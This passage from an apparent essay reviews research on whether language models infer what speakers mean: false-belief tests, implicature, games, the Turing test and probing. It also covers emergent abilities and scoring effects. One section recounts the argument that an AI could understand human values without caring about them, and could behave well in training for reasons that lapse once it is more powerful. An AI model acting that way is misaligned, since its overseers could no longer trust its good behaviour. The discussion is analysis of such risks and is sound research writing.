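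Machines have had narrow versions of this ability for a long time. Quanta Magazine's 2022 column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". A user could type it after an error, and the computer would guess what the failed command should have been. It worked surprisingly often, presumably because there are only a limited number of things a user typing commands could mean.

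**Irony and exaggeration.** If a friend complains that her kettle cost a thousand dollars, the listener has to notice that the price is unlikely and that people exaggerate when they are annoyed. In Goodman and Frank's model, the listener is unsure whether the speaker wants to convey the price, her feelings about it, or both. The listener infers the topic and the meaning together, and because the stated price is so implausible, annoyance becomes the better explanation. With a wider range of feelings, the same model can also predict how people interpret irony. The listener needs to know roughly what kettles cost and how people tend to feel about overpaying.

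An instruction can rest on a false belief. For example, someone who is about to change a light fitting asks you to switch off the left-hand breaker, which she thinks controls the light but actually controls the freezer. Doing only what she asks would spoil the food and leave her at risk of an electric shock. To help her, you have to keep track of how the house is wired, how she thinks it is wired, and what she wants, which is to avoid a shock.

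A listener can allow for a speaker's ignorance more easily than for her errors. In a study that Goodman and Frank report, people heard statements such as "some of the letters have checks inside" from speakers who had or had not opened every letter. A speaker who hasn't opened them all may say "some" because she doesn't know about the rest. People's judgements changed with what the speaker could have known, and the model predicted the changes. But the speakers were never wrong, so listeners didn't need to keep track of a false picture of the world as well as their own.

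**A speaker who lies.** The basic model cannot represent a liar. A false utterance makes L0 give the true meaning a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so S1 never says anything false. To handle lies, a listener has to consider speakers who want him to believe something false. He needs to know what the speaker would gain from deceiving him, what she knows, and whether her story fits the facts, because a well-planned lie may contain no clue in its wording.

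The philosopher Stephen Schiffer invented a case in which Alice wants Bob to leave, so she sings badly at the piano on purpose. She expects him to realise that she wants him gone and to leave partly for that reason, but she wants him to think that she is relying only on the noise. To understand her fully, Bob has to work out what she wants him to believe about her intentions. Schiffer added another layer of deception in a follow-up case and held that one could keep adding layers forever.

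A listener can match a person without working through the endless levels of what each thinks the other thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in practice people work out only a few levels. In several experiments that Goodman and Frank review, people did no better than chance when the answer required extra rounds of reasoning about each other, though a later study found signs of deeper reasoning in about 15 percent of participants.

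These cases overlap in difficulty. For example, a child's lie about a biscuit is easier to recognise than a stranger's dry joke. A case is hard mostly because of how much one must know to judge which meanings are likely and what else the speaker could have said. The calculation itself fits on a few lines, at least when there are few possible meanings and utterances. Goodman and Frank warn that it can become prohibitive when there are many of either, so a machine that handles open conversation must find some shortcut, as people apparently do.

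### The argument from perfect prediction

There is a more ambitious reason to think that the complete ability requires general intelligence. It resembles the argument that language understanding is AI-complete, but it starts from the people who speak and not from the subjects they discuss. It runs like this:

1. A complete model of a speaker would predict exactly what she will say in any situation.
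2. Some speakers are experts, and what they say includes diagnoses, proofs and working programs.
3. Anyone who can predict an expert's words exactly can give the same diagnoses and proofs, by saying whatever the expert would say.
4. A machine with a complete model of every speaker could therefore match every expert, at least at work that consists of words.

The third step is sound. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* likewise points out that if you knew exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself.

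*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) strengthens the argument. GPTs are language models that learn by predicting the next word of human text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that this training can make a model more intelligent than the people who wrote the text. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that someone multiplied to get it. The author only had to multiply, but a reader who wants to predict the primes has to factor the number, which is far harder. Similarly, anyone can make up nonsense words, but predicting which ones a given person will make up would take extraordinary knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky wrote that a GPT "is being asked to model what you were thinking".

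This makes the complete ability harder than the argument requires. If perfect prediction takes more intelligence than speaking does, a human-level AI wouldn't have the complete ability. No human has it either, even people who understand their friends very well.

Yudkowsky was describing what the training task rewards, but a model may never come close to doing the task perfectly. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this point in a reply to Yudkowsky, using the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would mean breaking the code, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem. But a program can win a third of its games by guessing, so winning that often doesn't show that it can break the code. Christiano agreed that a model would become much smarter than a human in the limit, but he expected AI to be transformative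 "well before approaching that limit".

Jan Kulveit, another researcher who replied, added that any real system has limited computing power and would waste it by trying to predict people's random slips, which he compared to predicting lottery numbers. A model can therefore get much better at predicting people without attempting most of the impossible cases.

The first premise is the weakest. Speaker modelling means inferring what a person believes and wants from something she has said. It doesn't require the listener to predict her words. A nurse can know that a surgeon who says "clamp" wants a clamp, and even that she wants it to stop the bleeding, without being able to perform the operation or say when a clamp will be needed. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes the same gap in chess. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win but couldn't predict its next move.

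The Rational Speech Act model doesn't seem to count against this objection, even though L1 uses a model of how the speaker chooses her words. L1 only has to compare how likely those words would be under each possible meaning. The nurse needs to know that a surgeon is much more likely to say "clamp" when he wants a clamp than when he wants scissors. She doesn't need to know which a good surgeon would want at that moment, although that would help if she misheard.

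The objection is weaker when an expert's meaning depends on her expertise. If the surgeon says "that shouldn't be there", the nurse may need to know a good deal of anatomy to understand what the surgeon has noticed and what she now fears. If the surgeon gives an instruction because she has mistaken one vessel for another, only someone who can tell the vessels apart will realise that she is about to do something she doesn't want. At that moment the listener has to know more than the surgeon does. So modelling a speaker can require much of her knowledge, though not all of her abilities.

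### Which version could be late

There is no obvious reason why everyday speaker modelling should appear late. It requires knowledge that ordinary adults share and have often written down, along with a few levels of reasoning about other minds, and a machine could be useful with less. It is also the kind of speaker modelling developers need most if they want machines to do what people mean. How well current systems do it is an empirical question.

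In a much more demanding version, a machine would understand every kind of expert as well as that expert's colleagues do, including when she is mistaken or lying. This would take specialist knowledge in every field, and it is hard to see how a machine could have all of that and still be far from human-level AI, though it might be unable to do the experts' work. This ability could plausibly be among the last to arrive, but it would probably come one field at a time, so forecasters would see partial forms first.

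Perfect prediction of what people will say would come even later, if at all. No human can do it, and Christiano thinks AI will transform the world without it. If he is right, its lead time would be negative, meaning it would appear only after the singularity.

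## How well language models infer what a speaker means

By 2023, the best language models could answer many of the questions psychologists use to test whether children understand what other people believe. Researchers still disagree about whether the models work out what someone thinks or just recognise a familiar kind of question. Much of the later testing checks whether the models' answers stay right when the situation changes. If they do, a developer who wants a machine to follow instructions may not care which explanation is correct.

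### False-belief stories

The usual test of theory of mind is a short story about someone who believes something false. In one version, a character finds an opaque bag labeled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. In another, someone moves a cup from the table to the shelf after the main character has left the kitchen. A child passes by saying that the first character expects chocolate and that the second will look for the cup on the table. Younger children tend to answer with what they themselves know: popcorn and the shelf.

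The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave both kinds of story to 11 language models and compared the results with earlier studies of children. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks by hand so that the models could not have memorised the answers, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The models did well enough to support the conclusion that either theory of mind had emerged in them without anyone planning it, or the classic tests do not measure it. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) calls this conclusion controversial.

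The psychologist Tomer Ullman soon showed, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), that this performance broke down when he changed small details of the stories. For instance, when he made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, the model still answered that she expected chocolate. A model that kept track of what she could see would not make this mistake, which might well come from having learned how such stories usually go.

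Ullman thought that failures like this should count for more than a good average. That seems right for judging whether a model reasons about minds as people do, but it is too strict for judging whether the model is useful, since people misread stories too. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a milder form of the same weakness. It passed tests that used a harder kind of story, about what one character thinks another character thinks, but did not always pass reworded versions.

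In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with human participants on a wider collection of tests. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tests and beat them on irony and other non-literal speech. Irony tests measure the ability to infer what a speaker means much more directly than the popcorn story does. But the tests came from earlier studies, so GPT-4 may have seen similar ones in training.

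### Implied meaning

In 2023, Laura Ruis and colleagues tested whether models can work out what a speaker implies, and reported that "fine-tuning strategy matters". Fine-tuning is further training after a model has learned to predict text, often to make it follow instructions. If the choice of fine-tuning strategy makes a large difference, the ability depends on more than the model's general capability. That year, Jennifer Hu and colleagues compared models with people on several kinds of non-literal language. The largest models were usually right, and when they were wrong they tended, like people, to choose the literal reading.

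*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) similarly compares five models with a group of people. For remarks that expressed a feeling, GPT-4's interpretations closely matched the people's, with an R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored 0.82. The smaller models did worse overall and had different weaknesses. The experimenters wrote all the remarks themselves, which probably made the speakers' intentions clearer than in ordinary talk.

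Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, included conversations not written for a test. They collected 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up remark that withdraws or weakens it. In one example, Bo asks Aya whether he can help with anything, and Aya replies that she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, implying that Cai needs Bo's help. Aya then adds that Cai must have got around to it by now, so Bo should no longer think Cai needs his help.

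The models had to label the implied statement true or false, with and without the follow-up. Ninety people rated how likely the same statements were. The table shows the share of statements that people and the best model accepted when given only the first remark.

| Source of the implicature | Items | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all" | 46 | 1.00 | 1.00 (Gemma 3 27B) |
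| Newspaper articles | 31 | 0.90 | 0.94 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Scripted dialogues | 144 | 0.91 | 0.81 (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Recorded telephone conversations | 50 | 0.78 | 0.60 (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The perfect score in the first row means little, since two models also got every "some" item right without seeing the remark or its context, presumably because "not all" is usually a safe guess.

The low score in the last row is also hard to interpret. The implied statement counted as correct in every item, so a model that always answered "true" would have scored 100 percent, and one that answered "true" only when the statement was certain would have scored badly. In one telephone call, the speaker says that they live close to the golf course, and the expected conclusion is that they play golf near home. A listener could understand the speaker and still not be sure of that. The standard was also easier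 for people, who passed an item if their average rating was higher than usual for them, whereas a model had to favour "true" over "false".

A fairer measure is whether the listener's confidence falls after the speaker withdraws the implication. In the telephone conversations, people's confidence fell in 92 percent of cases and the best model's in 84 percent. With 50 items, that is a difference of four conversations, compared with nine in the last row of the table. People had a larger lead when a listener had to get both steps right, which they did in 72 percent of the calls and the best model did in 40 percent. This combined score has the same problem with cautious models. GPT-5.4 scored only 32 percent, but the researchers estimated its confidence from ten answers, so if it had said "false" all ten times at the start, its confidence could not have fallen.

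The models probably understand natural conversation less well than people do. The size of the gap is uncertain, and measuring it would require more conversations and a balanced set of true and false statements.

### Games against other minds

In a game, unlike in a written story or conversation, the other player reacts to what the model does, so the model has to keep revising its view of what that player expects. These games mostly involve no speech, so they measure theory of mind more than speaker modelling, but a listener needs some of the same ability to track what another person thinks in order to understand a speaker who is mistaken or lying.

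In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that took account of what the employee probably expected. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. GPT-4.1 earned much less, averaging 18.5, but it averaged 27.8, level with people, when the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with 184 human players, GPT-5 did better than people and adjusted to opponents who reasoned more deeply.

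The instruction to predict may not have made the models think about the employer's mind, because two other models also earned more under it without predicting well. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, though its predictions were worse than chance. DeepSeek's rose from 18.0 to 25.1, with predictions no better than chance. Those two models must have gained from something other than accurate predictions, perhaps from switching between working and shirking more often, which was associated with higher payoffs across the groups.

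In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested separately how well a model infers an opponent's belief and how well it acts on that belief. The game was repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The opponents were programs that updated an exact probability after every round, so the researchers could look up what they believed. GPT-5.4 made the best available choice 66.7 percent of the time, which rose to 96.3 percent when the researchers told it what its opponent believed. In a separate test, it had to infer the belief from the earlier rounds. Its estimates were less accurate than answering "50 percent" every time, with a mean squared error of 0.027 compared with 0.013.

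The samples were small (54 decisions in the first test and 24 matches in the second), and the opponents were learning algorithms rather than people. But the result suggests that GPT-5.4 is much better at using a belief than at inferring it from someone's behaviour. Speakers usually give listeners more help than these opponents gave, because they choose their words to be understood.

Another game comes closer to communication. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, gave two copies of a model different professions and showed both the same four words. In an invented example, a baker and a firefighter might see "bread", "hose", "heat" and "time". The copies won if they picked the same word without talking to each other.

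If the baker and the firefighter know each other's jobs, the obvious choice is "heat", which relates to both. If she knows that he is a firefighter but he doesn't know that she is a baker, she should pick "hose", because he has no reason to think of bread. He knows that she knows his job, so he should pick "hose" too. If neither knows the other's job, they should pick "time", which has nothing to do with either job.

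Two players who picked at random would agree on the right word once in sixteen games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's strongest model in the study, succeeded nearly every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models succeeded in only 20 to 30 percent of games in the second. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini struggled unless the researchers told it to think about what its partner knew. Players usually failed by picking the word that suited their own profession, as if their partner could see that profession, which is similar to the young child's mistake with the popcorn.

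No people played the game, so it is not clear how bad these results are. Many human bakers might also pick "bread". Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have helped it recognise the intended word. But the same model could handle one kind of ignorance and not another, and a single score for "theory of mind" would hide that difference.

### Answering a question and acting on the answer

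Knowing what somebody believes is useful to an assistant only if it changes what the assistant does. A model might correctly say that a user mistakenly thinks her Monday meeting is on Tuesday, and then book her train for Tuesday anyway.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the usual false-belief task by giving models a belief and asking them to make a character hold it. The models could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. To make Olivia believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it is on the desk, for instance, the model has to let her see the clock in the cupboard, send her out, and then move it to the desk. Some of the 600 tasks required one character to hold a belief about another's belief. Forty people did the same tasks with a click-and-drag display.

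GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 percent of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. Its results varied more than theirs when the researchers moved the same task to a different setting, such as from a hotel to a military base. The researchers also turned each task into questions about a finished story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse at acting than at answering these questions. On the false-belief tasks, its odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act. GPT-5 showed no significant difference. Since the gap was large in one good model and small or absent in another, it is unlikely to be inherent to language models.

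The human score should be treated with some caution because the participants were recruited from an online panel, had passed two simple tasks beforehand, and used a different interface from the models. They may also have been less careful than they would be with a real colleague.

Language models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to, but they rarely ask the user to clarify it. For example, if someone asks who played Annie, the answer depends on whether she means the film of 1982, 1999 or 2014. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, the models nearly always answered it. Even the models most inclined to ask what the user meant did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous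 questions.

Part of this gap may come from the way Su and Cardie measured recognition. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would recognise all the ambiguous ones without understanding any of them. But the difference between 60 percent and 5 percent is too large for false alarms to explain all of it. Su and Cardie suspect that training is responsible, because human raters reward answers that look helpful, and a clarifying question looks less helpful than an answer. The models were also old by the time the study came out, and the newest were GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

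If they are right, different training should help, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a method that starts with a complete request, such as a detailed description of a picture of a family at breakfast. The researchers remove some of the details and give the rest to a model, which may ask a few questions of a simulated user who knows the full description. They score each question by how much it should improve the final result. Asking what the family is eating may help a lot or not at all, depending on how much the user cares about that detail. Models trained this way chose substantially better questions, and the improvement carried over to human users.

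Training aimed at theory of mind in general has helped users less. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied four techniques that raise scores on story-based tests to GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. None reliably helped the models work with a user on mathematics, programming or editing. On one set of school and college subjects, GPT-4o's score rose from 83.2 to 83.4 at most. The techniques did improve GPT-4o's replies in simulated counselling, but when 100 people compared the versions in conversation, the improvement was often too slight for them to notice.

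These techniques may have taught the models to do well on stories without making them better at modelling people. A user working on a mathematics problem may also make her wishes so clear that a better guess at them adds little. Either way, a rising score on story-based tests is weak evidence that a model has become better at doing what its users mean.

### The Turing test

In the Turing test, the machine has to keep up a whole conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants talk to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then say which was the person. Participants who could not tell the two apart would choose the machine half the time. When the models were told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose GPT-4.5 in 73 percent of cases and Llama 3.1 405B in 56 percent. They chose GPT-4o, a baseline, in 21 percent.

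ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's own words back into questions, passed as human in 23 percent of its conversations. It has no model of the speaker, so this result shows how often a machine can pass by luck or by being unlike what people expect from a modern one. GPT-4.5's result is much too high for that explanation. To be more convincing than the human participants, it had to interpret the other person's remarks in a way that seemed natural.

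But five minutes of small talk leaves out most of the hard cases. The judge is trying to unmask the machine, so she seldom needs it to work out what she wants, and a witty evasion may work better than a correct interpretation. The persona also made a large difference to how human the machine seemed, which has more to do with style than with understanding. The result is a good reason to drop the claim that a machine must have human-level AI to pass for a person in a short chat, but the 50 telephone conversations are a better measure of how well a model infers what a speaker means.

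### Whether the models represent the speaker

These tests all measure a model's behavior. Some researchers have instead looked inside models to see whether they represent anything about the person who wrote the text. In 2022, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas gave a reason to expect that they do. Models learn from text by many authors with different beliefs and aims. A model can predict the second half of a document better if it infers from the first half what the author believes and wants, so training rewards that inference, even though nobody tells the model what any author was thinking.

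Researchers can check for such a record with a probe, a simple program that tries to read a fact from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In 2024, Wentao Zhu and colleagues used probes to read what different characters in a story believed. They then altered the numbers, which changed the model's answers to questions about beliefs. This second step matters because a probe can find information that the model never uses. In the same year, Yida Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot's internal numbers also encoded guesses about the user, such as age and education, and that altering those numbers changed the chatbot's replies.

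Representing what a story character believes is closer to modelling a speaker than representing a user's age is, but a character in a story of a few sentences has far fewer thoughts to track than a person who has been talking for an hour. These studies make it less likely that models answer belief questions correctly only by matching words. They do not show that a model keeps an accurate picture of its user throughout a conversation, and the results on telephone calls and hide-and-seek suggest that current models often don't.

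### Grading the forecast

Language models became useful at inferring what speakers mean before the singularity, which had not begun by October 2026. It is hard to say exactly when they reached this point, but 2023 is a reasonable date because GPT-4 could interpret most everyday requests and did well on tests of irony and false belief.

The forecast is wrong about where this everyday ability falls in the order. Machines could interpret indirect requests well before they could do many other things that people do, such as find and repair a leak in an unfamiliar house. Judging the forecast strictly would require a list of abilities drawn up beforehand, which devi did not supply, but only an odd list would put inferring what people mean in everyday conversation near the end.

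The interval is harder to grade because its end date is unknown. If t(X) is 2023, S − t(X) will be more than three years unless the singularity starts at once, so anyone who meant "within a year or two" was wrong. Someone who meant "within ten years" will be right only if the singularity begins by 2033. The original remark said "imminent", which most people would not use for something ten years away.

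The forecast is also wrong about the ability to infer what a speaker means as well as a careful human listener would in every situation. Scores on scripted dialogues and telephone calls show that weaker forms of this ability came years earlier. Whether the everyday ability came suddenly depends on how researchers score the smaller and older models.

Someone who believes the forecast can reply that it was only ever about the complete ability. The original wording supports this reply, since devi wrote about problems being "solved" and about "perfect" translation. Nobody has solved speaker modelling, and the 2026 results also support the reply to some extent, since people still did better than the models in natural conversation.

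The forecast can survive any result unless its defenders say in advance what would count as "complete". Otherwise they can keep changing the standard. A sceptic might have pointed to false-belief stories in 2022, to stories with transparent bags in 2023, and to telephone calls in 2026, and each complaint may have been fair at the time.

Researchers could test how well a model infers what speakers mean by recording several hundred unscripted conversations, some of them between specialists in fields such as surgery and tax law, and keeping the recordings private. Soon afterwards, they would ask each speaker separately what she meant, what she believed at the time, and whether she was joking or trying to mislead anyone. The model would then judge statements about the speakers. Half of the statements would be false, so the model couldn't score well by accepting or rejecting most of them. In a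 second part, the model would receive requests and either carry them out or ask a question first, and the people who made the requests would judge the result.

The comparison group would be people who work in the same field as the speaker, because a surgeon's colleagues catch mistakes that other listeners would miss. The model passes if it does at least as well as the average member of this group in every field, and separately on jokes, mistakes and lies. Its score also must not drop when the researchers change small details, as Ullman did. Requiring a perfect score would make no sense, because people accepted only 78 percent of the implicatures in the telephone calls.

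The defenders would also have to say how long "shortly" is and what event marks the start of the singularity. For example, they might predict that a model will first pass in the two years before AI systems start doing nearly all AI research without human help. If a model passed in 2028 and people were still doing much of that research in 2031, the prediction would be false. It would also be false if AI took over the research before any model had passed.

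### Understanding what people want and caring about it

An older dispute about machines that understand instructions is sometimes cited as a failed forecast that speaker modelling would arrive late. It began with a hopeful argument that a dangerous AI would have to be very intelligent, and a very intelligent AI would understand what people mean when they tell it to be friendly, so it would not wipe them out through a silly misreading. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore concluded that "Dumb AIs, in other words, are not an existential threat," because a machine too confused to understand such an instruction would never become powerful.

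Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered in 2013 that this confuses knowing what people want with wanting it too. He agreed that a superintelligence should "understand your meaning better than you do", but argued that its programmers have to give the first version its goals before it is intelligent enough to understand what they had in mind. If they get the goals slightly wrong, a later version may see the mistake and have no reason to correct it, because it pursues the goals it has. Telling it to do what they mean doesn't help unless they have already built a machine that acts on such a request.

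In 2023, Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, argued that GPT-4 should change people's minds about part of this question. When asked whether an outcome would be good or bad, GPT-4 gave roughly the answer a sensible person would. Barnett thought earlier writers had considered it hard to build something that could judge outcomes this well and that developers could consult. He said he was not claiming they had predicted that AI would never understand human values.

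Bensinger, Yudkowsky and other critics replied that they had expected an advanced AI to know what people value, but had doubted that anyone could make it care about those values. The 2013 text clearly supports them on this point. A model that describes human values accurately has shown that it knows them, but its description is weak evidence of what it would do if it were far more capable.

But that reply doesn't fully answer Barnett's point, which was partly about when machines would come to understand human values. If a machine as limited as GPT-4 already understands them fairly well, developers can use it to check plans or train other systems while people are still in charge. That understanding would come too late for developers to use if machines gained it only after becoming superintelligent. Critics who say only that they always expected machines to understand human values haven't said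 whether they expected this before or after superintelligence.

In the 2013 text, Bensinger considered the order in which AI abilities might appear, but he set no dates. He worried that people might learn to build a "decent artificial programmer" before an "excellent artificial ethicist". Since a system that writes better AI programs might be enough to start an intelligence explosion, he thought the explosion could begin before any machine understood human values well. He presented this as a danger to prepare for, not as a prediction.

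GPT-4 makes the danger look smaller in one way, because an ordinary grasp of what people want came early, though it is still unclear whether an excellent grasp will come in time. It also weakens an assumption in the argument. Bensinger pictured programmers writing a goal by hand for a machine that could not yet understand it, but developers now start with a model that understands much of language and train it to follow instructions. This could make it easier to get the model to pursue what they mean. The critics can answer that training rewards behaviour, and that a model could behave well for reasons that would stop applying once it became more powerful.

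In Su and Cardie's experiment, the models could often tell that a question was ambiguous but usually answered as if it were clear, probably because raters had rewarded them for answering. The example is small and harmless, and it does not show that a model has aims of its own, but it does show that developers cannot assume a model will act on what it understands. It also shows that they can study the problem now, with systems weak enough to retrain when something goes wrong.

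## Sudden jumps in test scores and gradual gains beneath them

Someone who expects an ability to arrive late may also expect it to arrive all at once, with no weaker forms to give warning. Some test results for language models look like this, with small models doing no better than guessing, large ones doing well, and little in between. Researchers disagree about whether the abilities themselves jump or only the scores do.

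### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As models get larger, their scores stay near the level of guessing and then rise sharply, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

Addition was an early example. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), came in eight sizes, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table shows how often each size correctly added two two-digit numbers.

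| Parameters | Correct with no worked example | Correct with 50 worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 350 million | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| 760 million | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 2.5% | 11.9% |
| 13 billion | 15.4% | 55.5% |
| 175 billion | 76.9% | 100.0% |

With 50 examples in the prompt, GPT-3's addition score rises from 11.9 to 55.5 percent when the model roughly doubles in size. But the size at which GPT-3 seems able to add depends on how many examples the prompt includes. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 15.4 percent of the time with no examples and 73 percent with one.

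People can also misjudge why an ability is missing. Even the largest GPT-3, given one example, scored about as well as chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying another design. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with the same basic design and about eight times the training compute. A forecaster who had accepted the developers' explanation would have wrongly expected the ability to require a new design.

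Wei and colleagues, whose work made the idea of emergence famous, also sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They judged only 67 of the tasks, about a third, to be emergent, meaning that scores jumped suddenly. Scores rose smoothly on 58, no model beat chance on 45, and the other 40 fit none of these descriptions.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers also use "emergent" more loosely, for any ability that nobody trained a model to have. Such an ability may be surprising even if it grew gradually.

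### All-or-nothing scoring

Wei and colleagues had already measured cross-entropy loss on six emergent tasks. This loss falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answer. Among the small models, it fell steadily as model size increased, even while their scores stayed near the level of guessing.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo based a general criticism on this kind of result in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts, they argued that many jumps come from scoring rules that give no credit for partly correct answers. When they plotted the same kinds of results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth. They accepted that some jumps might be real.

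Suppose, as with the 200-step job, that errors are independent and nobody corrects them. A machine that is 90 percent reliable per step completes a 50-step task 0.5 percent of the time (0.90^50), and one that is 99 percent reliable completes it 60.5 percent of the time (0.99^50). The table shows results for an imaginary machine whose error rate halves every year.

| Year | Error rate per step | Average steps right, out of 50 | Chance of completing the task |
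|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 40 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 10% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 47.5 | 7.7% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 48.8 | 28.2% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 49.4 | 53.3% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 49.7 | 73.1% |

A tester who counts only the tasks the machine completes sees almost no progress until year 2 and a rapid rise after that, even though most of the machine's improvement in correct steps comes before year 2.

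A pass mark can have the same effect on a task with only one step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example in which a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, but the test reports only whether the score exceeds a threshold. On a multiple-choice question, a model might raise the probability of the right option from 5 to 30 percent without getting a point, because it still assigns 31 percent to a wrong one. Another small gain would then earn full marks. But questions on a test usually differ in difficulty, so models should pass these thresholds at different sizes and the average should rise gradually. A sharp rise in the average suggests that many questions share an obstacle.

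Wrong answers can reveal progress below such a threshold. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes asking models of different sizes who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest models gave the right names very little probability. Larger ones identified the question as being about a president but favoured George Washington both times. Only the largest got both right. On the second question, the middle group would score zero, like the smallest models, even though it had identified half of what the speaker wanted.

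All-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain GPT-3's addition results. We can estimate the reliability per digit by taking the cube root of each score, assuming that every answer has three digits and that all digits are equally hard. With 50 examples, this gives about 36 percent at 1.3 billion parameters, 49 percent at 6.7 billion and 82 percent at 13 billion. Improvement starts earlier on this measure, but the last step is still large. The assumptions are crude, since carrying makes some digits harder than others, but partial credit would probably have softened the jump without removing it.

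Partial credit also matters less to someone who needs the whole task done. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) observe in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that in many practical settings the measure people care about is itself discontinuous. A program that books 45 of the 50 parts of a journey correctly may leave the traveller stranded. For her, the ability does arrive suddenly, in year 4 or 5. A researcher who wants advance warning should count the steps the program gets right.

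### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Some jumps remain under less strict scoring. Wei and colleagues found jumps under every partial-credit measure they tried on three tasks in which models write out an answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) cite a finding from Schaeffer's own group that about 8 percent of the BIG-Bench tasks with the most abrupt gains stayed emergent.

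*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by training loss instead of size. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. At a loss of 2.2, a model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of about 11 percent (e^−2.2). The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 sets of questions.

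On eight sets, including reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved from the beginning. The other four consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, in English and Chinese. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb.

Du and colleagues then scored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, improved earlier, but the researchers were right to discount this because a model can improve its score just by becoming less confident in its guesses. A model that picks one of four options at random with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option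 25 percent has a better score of 0.75.

This is good evidence of a real threshold on the exams, but the scores rise gradually after it. A forecaster who missed the threshold would still see the models do poorly for a while before they did well.

The threshold may also have little to do with the knowledge that the exams test. Zhao and colleagues note that scores on MMLU, the English exam used by Du's group, jump once a model learns the multiple-choice format. Before then, a model might be able to name the capital of Peru but not answer with a letter. The probability of the correct letter would stay flat while the model learned more facts, so even a continuous measure could miss the gradual gain. The format can't explain the threshold on the word problems, for which models write out their answers. But the test marks those answers only right or wrong, so the explanation from many steps may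 apply to them.

Others trace the jumps to one general skill, in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a conclusion by Lu and colleagues that supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. In-context learning could explain why several abilities seem to appear together. If larger models get better at it predictably, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* reports some researchers arguing, the jumps may be less mysterious than they look when each ability is graphed separately.

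### Differences between training runs

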